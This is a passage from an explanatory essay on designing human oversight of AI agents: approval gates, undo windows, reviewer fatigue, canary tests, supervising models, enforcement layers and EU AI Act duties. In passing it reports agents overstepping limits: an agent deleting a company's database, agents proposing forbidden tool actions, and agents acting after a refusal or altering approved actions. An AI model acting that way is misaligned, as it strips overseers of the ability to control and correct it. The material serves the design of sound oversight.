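The EU's AI Act addresses the reviewer's abilities more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

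These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. So as of December 2026, a recruiter's employer has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not yet with Article 14 of the AI Act.

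Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but lists only the Act's transparency rules for a typical coding agent. Article 14 would probably not have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The paper also reports that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents as of early 2026.

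The listed powers are also of limited use for an agent's irreversible actions, such as sending an email, because they help only if the overseer gets a chance to use them beforehand. For the most part, the article requires only that oversight be possible. It goes further for systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that frameworks like this one barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require of them at each decision.

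### Who takes the blame

Nominal review can be worse than none, because it gives everyone else somebody to blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses a similar image, the "liability sponge".

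One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Elish argued that people focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then required them to do it in an emergency. The purchasing manager could end up in a similar position. If one of Cobb's hinges injures a customer, the company can produce a record of her approving the order.

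The usual reply is that a named reviewer has a reason to be careful, which nobody has if the order carries no name. A manager who knows she will have to answer for each order may read more of them, and may refuse to work under a system that makes reading them impossible.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 gives some support to both views. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road while its safety driver was watching a show on her phone. American investigators concluded that the driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. To that extent she deserved blame, and the threat of blame gives other safety drivers a reason to pay attention. But the investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching an automated system, although prosecutors charged only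 the driver.

Blame can improve review only where the reviewer is able to do better. Threatening the manager won't give her more time or put the certificate on her screen, and it may teach her to reject anything unusual or write a note that protects her. Incentives can also fail when people have a choice. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, although many of these users are risking their own work. They may have weighed the risk sensibly, but it did not make them want to review every command.

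It would make more sense to hold the manager responsible for what she could have caught, and whoever decided on 400 requests a day responsible for the rest. That person can also be identified, and can reduce the number.

### Telling review from a formality

An outsider can check much of this without knowing what goes on in the reviewer's head.

| What to check | Review | Formality |
|---|---|---|
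| Slip in a bad request | The reviewer usually refuses it | It goes through |
| Refuse a request | The action doesn't happen | It has already happened, or the agent does it another way |
| Compare what the reviewer approved with what the agent did | They match | The agent changed something afterwards |
| Compare routine requests with risky ones | Risky ones get more time and more questions | All get the same few seconds |
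| See what happens to people who refuse | Nothing | They miss a target or get a complaint |

Planting bad requests is the most direct test, because it measures what the reviewer does with one. Mitchell and colleagues call these requests "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining for the reviewer. The company has to make sure that approving a canary has no effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that testers saw. It should also vary the canaries, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and go on missing real errors.

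The other signs need more care. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people learn to satisfy a measure once it becomes a target. If a company rewards slow approvals, its staff can open a request and do something else before approving it. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be worse. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers who fixed a silent fault went without typing for 62% of the task on average, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading.

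Written reasons are harder to fake. Reviewers usually have to justify only their refusals, which makes approval the easier choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends also asking for reasons when they approve, and auditing a sample of those approvals. If the manager's reason for approving Cobb is "cheapest certified supplier", an auditor can look up the certificate and see that she never checked it.

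None of these tests has a set pass mark. If the furniture maker plants 20 bad orders and the manager catches 12, she probably catches somewhere between 40% and 80% of bad orders in general. At 60%, four in ten bad orders would still go out. The company might accept that rate for hinges it can return, but not for payments it can't recover.

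## Which decisions should be reviewed, and how?

A manager who can carefully review only some of an agent's decisions has to let the others stand. This isn't always a loss, because people sometimes make decisions final on purpose. In arbitration, for example, two sides agree to let a private arbitrator, rather than a court, settle their dispute, and to accept the result even if they think it is wrong.

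Under the Federal Arbitration Act, an American court may set aside an arbitrator's decision on only a few grounds, such as fraud, evident bias, refusing to hear important evidence, or exceeding the powers the parties gave. Ordinary mistakes of fact or law are not among them. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), an arbitrator read a contract as allowing a doctor to bring claims against an insurer on behalf of other doctors as well as himself. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let this reading stand. Justice Kagan wrote that the Court had to ask only whether the arbitrator had interpreted the contract, not whether he had done so correctly, so his reading held "however good, bad, or ugly". Like the rulings of Hart's official scorer, his reading was final even though it could have been wrong.

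The usual argument for limiting review is speed. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant had agreed that a court could overturn the arbitrator's decision for legal error. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act did not let them add this ground for review, and said that limited review preserves arbitration's virtue of "resolving disputes straightaway". But the landlord and tenant had wanted a slower, more accurate process, so the people involved don't always prefer speed. Speed matters more when waiting would defeat the purpose of the decision, as when a bank's fraud software has to accept or block a card payment while the customer is standing at the till.

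Finality also ends arguments, which lets other people make plans. Cobb can start cutting the steel for an order of hinges if the furniture maker can't cancel it, but might wait or charge more if the furniture maker had a month to change its mind.

A decision that nobody can change is also harder to influence. Suppose an agent scores suppliers' bids and a manager can alter any score. A losing supplier can lobby the manager, and the manager can help a friend. Taking away the manager's power to alter scores prevents this, although someone could still influence the scores beforehand by rewriting the agent's instructions.

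A reviewer may also be worse than the agent at making the decision. Parties often choose an arbitrator who knows their trade, such as cocoa shipping, while a judge may have no experience of it. If an agent is right 99% of the time and its reviewer 90%, letting the reviewer substitute her own answer every time would increase the number of mistakes. She helps only if the agent was wrong in most of the cases where she overrules it.

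A company could review its agent's decisions on the same grounds that arbitration law allows. It could accept the agent's choice among certified suppliers without rechecking it, but cancel an order if the agent used an uncertified supplier or followed instructions that an outsider planted. The comparison is limited because the two sides in an arbitration have agreed, at least formally, to accept mistakes, while a client whose files the agent deletes usually hasn't.

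### When approval is worth its cost

A simple test can help a company decide whether a person should approve an action beforehand. Approval pays when

p·d·L·(1−r) > c + (1−p)·f·B

The left side is the loss that approval prevents, and the right side is the cost of approval. The numbers below are invented and describe an agent that makes large payments to suppliers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
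| p | Chance that the action is a mistake | 1% |
| d | Chance that the reviewer catches a mistake | 60% |
| L | Loss from a mistake | $200,000 |
| r | Share of the loss the company could recover later | 0 |
| c | Cost of one review | $40 |
| f | Share of good actions the reviewer wrongly blocks | 3% |
| B | Cost of each good action wrongly blocked | $1,000 |

Without review, the expected loss is $2,000 per payment (1% of $200,000). A reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes prevents $1,200 of that loss and leaves $800. Her time costs $40, and the good payments she blocks cost another $29.70 on average (99% × 3% × $1,000). At a total cost of $69.70, requiring her approval is clearly worthwhile.

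Now suppose the bank offers an undo window in which the company can recover 95% of the loss from mistaken payments. With the window alone, the expected loss is $100. Adding approval would cut the loss to $40, but it would cost $69.70, more than the $60 it saves. So the same payment, made by the same agent under the same instructions, needs approval if it is final but not if the company can reverse it.

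The 95% has to include the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time. If four in ten mistakes go unnoticed until the window has closed, r can't be higher than 60%, and the window leaves $800, just as approval did. Undo windows therefore work best for mistakes that quickly become obvious. An employee who can't open her report will complain the same morning, but a supplier might take a month to ask about a missing payment.

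With these numbers and no chance of recovery, the threshold at which approval becomes worthwhile is a loss of about $11,600 ($69.70 ÷ (1% × 60%)). The company might let its agent make smaller payments without approval, as long as a mistake would cost no more than the payment. An $8,000 order for hinges is below the threshold, but if a chair collapsed because of the hinges, the loss could be far more than $8,000.

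### What happens to the reviewer after 58 requests

The test treats d as fixed, but approval fatigue means that d can fall as requests multiply. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, and then gets two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. In symbols, after n requests and with a capacity of C,

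d = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Suppose her capacity is 25 and each payment is $20,000, with the other numbers unchanged. Early in the day, approval costs $69.70 per payment and saves $200. By the 58th request, d has fallen to 34% and approval saves only $68, so from then on it costs more than it saves.

Each review therefore makes later reviews less reliable. In the paper's simulation of 125 deliberately difficult actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 did best when software sent her 64% of them. Dangerous actions then got through 42% of the time, compared with 57% when she had to review everything. The simulation generously assumes that she starts out perfect, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

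*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models a different problem, in which unreviewed mistakes lead to further mistakes. If mistakes were independent, a company should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise review none. But if an agent builds on its own unreviewed work, the harm per action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. Reviewing some actions can then be worthwhile even when each review costs more than the harm from a single action. In the paper's example, the initial harm is a third of the cost of a review, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That share depends on how quickly mistakes spread, and the model doesn't account for mistakes that reviewers miss.

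### Losses that don't fit the formula

The error rate, p, is often the hardest number to estimate. An agent that has made 300 payments without a mistake could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 1%. For payments of $200,000, the expected loss could then be anything from almost nothing to $2,000 per payment. A good record is also weak evidence that the agent will resist fraud, because a criminal who plants a fake invoice will choose one the agent is likely to accept.

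The average loss can be small even when the company couldn't survive the worst one. A large firm can treat a 1% chance of losing $200,000 as a cost of $2,000, but a small firm might have to close if it lost that much. The small firm has good reason to pay more than $2,000 to avoid the risk, as people do when they buy insurance.

The test can also justify the wrong decision if other people bear the loss. A company that hosts clients' family photographs saves $40 each time it skips a review, but the clients lose the photographs if the agent's decision is wrong. The company might owe them very little under its terms of service. L has to include the clients' loss for the answer to be fair, whether or not a court would make the company pay.

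Some harm cannot sensibly be given a price. Compensation for a lost eye does not restore any sight, so r should not count it. For actions that could kill or maim someone, it makes more sense to decide first whether an agent may take them at all and, if so, to require a competent person's approval, even if the sum comes out against requiring it. The exception is when waiting is itself dangerous, as when a gas valve must be closed during a leak.

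### The power to stop, to undo or only to learn

Approval is one of several ways to check an agent, and they don't all give back the power that finality took away.

| Form | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Stopping each action | It causes delay, and reviewers get tired |
| Staged changes | Stopping or editing a whole batch before it takes effect | Some actions can't wait in a batch |
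| Undo window | Undoing the action | Somebody has to notice in time |
| Spending cap | Automatically stopping whatever exceeds the limit | Nobody examines what stays under it |
| Sampling | Stopping a few actions, or only learning about them if they are already final | Most actions go unchecked |
| Later audit | Learning what went wrong and preventing the next mistake | The original decision stands |

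Staging works well for files and code. The agent in the shared folder could have moved its 4,000 files to a holding folder for an employee to check before deleting them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how systems ask for approval, describes a coding agent, Devin, that stops twice for review. A person approves its plan, then later reviews its proposed changes before they are added to the project. Both stops are useful because the plan can't include anything the agent discovers later. A manager might approve "order from the cheapest certified supplier" and only see Cobb's name when the order is ready.

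A spending cap limits the loss from a mistake but doesn't change the chance of one. The company has to cap the total as well as each payment, or an agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment could make 50 payments of $900. Even then, the agent has the final say on all spending within both caps.

Sampling is poor at stopping any particular mistake. If a manager checks 5% of orders and catches 60% of the bad ones she sees, she stops 3% of bad orders. Sampling is much better at finding a mistake that keeps happening. After 50 bad orders, her sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling also gives the company an estimate of p, which it needs for the test.

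A company can learn from an audit only if the auditor can work out what happened. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of finished jobs, including what evidence the agents used and when someone could have stepped in. The reconstructions would show whether the logs are good enough.

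### Always, maybe and never irreversible

A company can't run the full test before every mouse click, so it needs a quick way to sort actions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one used in a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The developer puts each type of action in one of three classes.

| Class | Example | What happens |
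|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The system asks the user |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | An AI model judges whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action runs automatically |

In the middle class, the same kind of click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a fixed rule would either interrupt the user at every menu or let the agent buy the ticket without asking. Using a model to look at the context avoids this, but the model can misjudge a button as harmless, and then the user never sees the request. The outer classes depend on the developer's judgement, and Waghmare and Sufi's ratings showed how easily people can disagree about what is reversible.

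This method depends only on reversibility, which is roughly r in the test. It leaves out how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be, so a user must approve uploading a holiday photograph as well as a signed contract. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a broader rule. The agent should ask for approval if its chance of success is below some threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend on its own.

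The rule makes the agent ask if any one of these conditions is met, whereas the test multiplies the chance of a mistake by the loss. A thank-you email is irreversible but unlikely to do much harm, so the test would let the agent send it, while the rule would make it ask. The rule is a reasonable choice for a new agent, when nobody knows how likely it is to make a mistake. If the company never relaxed the rule, it would take up a lot of reviewers' time.

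### Holding back only what depends on the answer

Requiring approval causes less delay if the agent can do other work while it waits. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different devices, lets independent work continue while an action that needs consent is on hold. For example, an agent could look up a customer's history while it waits for a confirmation. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how to resume the action afterwards. The system saves the exact request, gives the agent a reference number for it, and lets the agent work on other tasks. If the approver agrees, the system carries out the saved request unchanged.

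Suppose the furniture maker's agent has asked the manager for permission to order hinges from Cobb. It can compare paint prices while it waits, but it shouldn't cancel the standing order with Alder or tell the factory when to expect Cobb's delivery. Both steps make sense only if she approves. If the agent takes them before she answers, refusing could leave the factory without hinges, so she would be much less free to refuse.

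Saving the request guarantees that the agent orders what the manager approved, but the order may no longer be a good one by the time she answers. After three days, the price may have risen or the factory may have bought hinges elsewhere. The system should recheck such facts before it acts, and ask her again if they have changed.

The company also has to decide what happens if she never answers. In *Nexus*, a question that expires unanswered doesn't count as approval. In *Braidwood*, by contrast, a recommendation took effect after a year unless the Secretary objected. Treating silence as refusal is safer for a payment, but it could be disastrous when a fire insurance policy needs renewing. The better default is usually the outcome that is easier to reverse.

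### Limits on a reviewer's workload

A review that comes too late can't stop or undo anything. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, compares the average wait for a reviewer with the time in which someone can still reverse the action. If the wait is longer, the review is ineffective.

Suppose requests arrive at random and one reviewer can handle about ten an hour. Under the standard queueing formula that *SARC* uses, the average wait is nine minutes when six requests arrive an hour and 54 minutes when nine do. At ten or more, the queue keeps growing. If the company can undo an action for only half an hour, the reviewer will reach most requests in time at six an hour, but will reach many too late at nine. Adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait at nine an hour to about a minute and a half.

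A company that can't afford a second reviewer can send its one reviewer fewer kinds of request or forbid some actions altogether. *SARC* also requires the system to treat a request as denied if no reviewer can reach it in time. The company shouldn't leave the review rule unchanged and let the queue grow, because the reviewer will then either skim the requests or answer them after the deadline.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When requests exceed a limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

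*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes that institutions receiving large amounts of AI-generated material set a fixed limit on total review time, such as 100 hours a week. Anyone who submits more than an allowance has to bear an extra cost before the submission can join the queue. A company could similarly charge a department for its agents' requests, which would give the department a reason to send fewer and better ones. The limit protects the quality of each review, but submissions beyond it have to wait, and some may wait too long.

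### One chance to step in

AI models can also act as reviewers, and they don't get tired as people do. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested how well they do this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where an agent handled refunds, cancellations, emails and stock. Before each irreversible action, a supervising model saw what the agent had done so far and what it was about to do. The supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per task and didn't know whether the agent would fail.

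The researchers then measured whether stepping in had helped. They restored the simulation to the moment before the action, made the supervisor's change, and let the same agent finish the task five times. They did the same with the agent's original action and compared the success rates, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help.

Five supervisors each watched the same 87 tasks, 62 of which were heading for failure. On those 62, the best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate by 45.5 percentage points. A small open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised it by 43.5 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol by 30.6. All five intervened on nearly every failing task, so they differed mainly in when they intervened and what they changed. Their failures suggest a weakness in approval systems that allow only "yes" or "no", since a reviewer may sense that something is wrong without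 knowing how to fix it.

The model that best explains a company's failures afterwards may not be its best live reviewer. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the whole task and knew it had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, much more than when it supervised live. In live supervision, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, which didn't stop the agent from making the same mistake later. Three other models took both tests and showed no clear gap, so this may be peculiar to GPT-6.1 Sol.

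Reviewers can also make things worse. In one of the after-the-fact tests, the reviewing model proposed changing a refund amount. The agent failed all five attempts with that change, but succeeded in three of five with its original action.

False alarms were uncommon for most supervisors, but they would matter more in ordinary use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stepped in on 3 of the 25 tasks that were going well, or 12%. If only 1% of tasks were heading for failure, a supervisor with that rate would interrupt about 119 good tasks in every 1,000 to reach 10 bad ones. These interruptions did almost no harm in the simulation because the agent usually finished the task anyway, but in a real shop they could delay a customer's refund. The study's exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because it used one simulated shop and small models as agents, and most of the failures came from a single model.

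### Why better instructions aren't enough

Better instructions can make mistakes less frequent without making them easier to reverse. If clearer wording cuts the chance of a mistaken $200,000 payment from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss falls from $2,000 to $200, but each mistake still costs $200,000. Jarmak (2026) similarly argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the damage an agent can do to a database depends on what it is able to do, which a warning in its instructions doesn't change.

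Enforcing the limit in software that the agent can't persuade to make an exception is more reliable. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, built a prototype in which every action passes through a separate layer that allows it, blocks it, alters it or asks a person. They tested it in three scenarios, including emergency response and supply chain management. In 25 runs of each, they deliberately showed every agent tools it wasn't allowed to use. The agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 forbidden actions in the three scenarios, and the layer stopped all of them.

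The perfect score shows only that the layer could apply rules the researchers had written down. A rule against sending an email that gives away a trade secret would be harder to write. A script also approved every request meant for a person, so the runs don't test human judgement. The more useful result is that the agents proposed between two and seven forbidden actions in each scenario, even when they weren't shown the extra tools. EU law may also push companies towards this kind of layer. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers will need to limit an agent's privileges outside the model.

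Enforced limits can also block good decisions. If the company blocks every payment above $10,000, its agent can't make a good payment of $12,000, and someone has to handle the exceptions. Instructions are still necessary, because a reviewer can't tell whether Cobb was a bad choice unless somebody has said what a good one is.

An undo window doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake. Railway's 48-hour window, for example, protects a customer whose agent deletes the wrong disk for a reason that no rule covered.

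### Who answers for making a decision final

Sometimes the test will favour finality, and the company will knowingly let its agent act with no way to stop or undo the action. Somebody then has to answer for that choice. The agent can't, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where control exists, so the purchasing manager shouldn't have to answer for it either if the company has taken away her power to cancel.

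That points to whoever decided to do without review and could have decided otherwise, often an executive who never sees an individual order. The company should record that person's name, the kind of action that is final, the reasons for making it final, the estimates of p, L and r behind the decision, and who would bear a loss. If a $200,000 payment then goes wrong, the executive has to explain those estimates and can't simply blame the agent.

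Whoever makes an AI agent's decisions final needs the power to make them reviewable again, and a reason to consider doing so. New evidence can change whether the decisions should stay final, for example if a sample of orders contains more mistakes than expected or a bank shortens the time allowed for undoing a transaction. A fixed end date also helps, because someone then has to justify the arrangement again for it to continue.

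A company can also make more of its agent's decisions final as the agent proves reliable. Jarmak recommends doing this for one kind of action at a time, without counting success at one kind as evidence about another. For example, 5,000 correct refunds are very little evidence about whether an agent should delete customer records. Jarmak also recommends always requiring approval for some actions.

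Sometimes the company using the agent didn't choose to make the agent's actions irreversible. If a platform's undo window doesn't cover requests from programs, the platform should be responsible for the gap. If a customer turns off a clearly offered undo window to save money, the customer is responsible. And if the data belongs to the customer's own clients, they should at least know that lost data can't be recovered.
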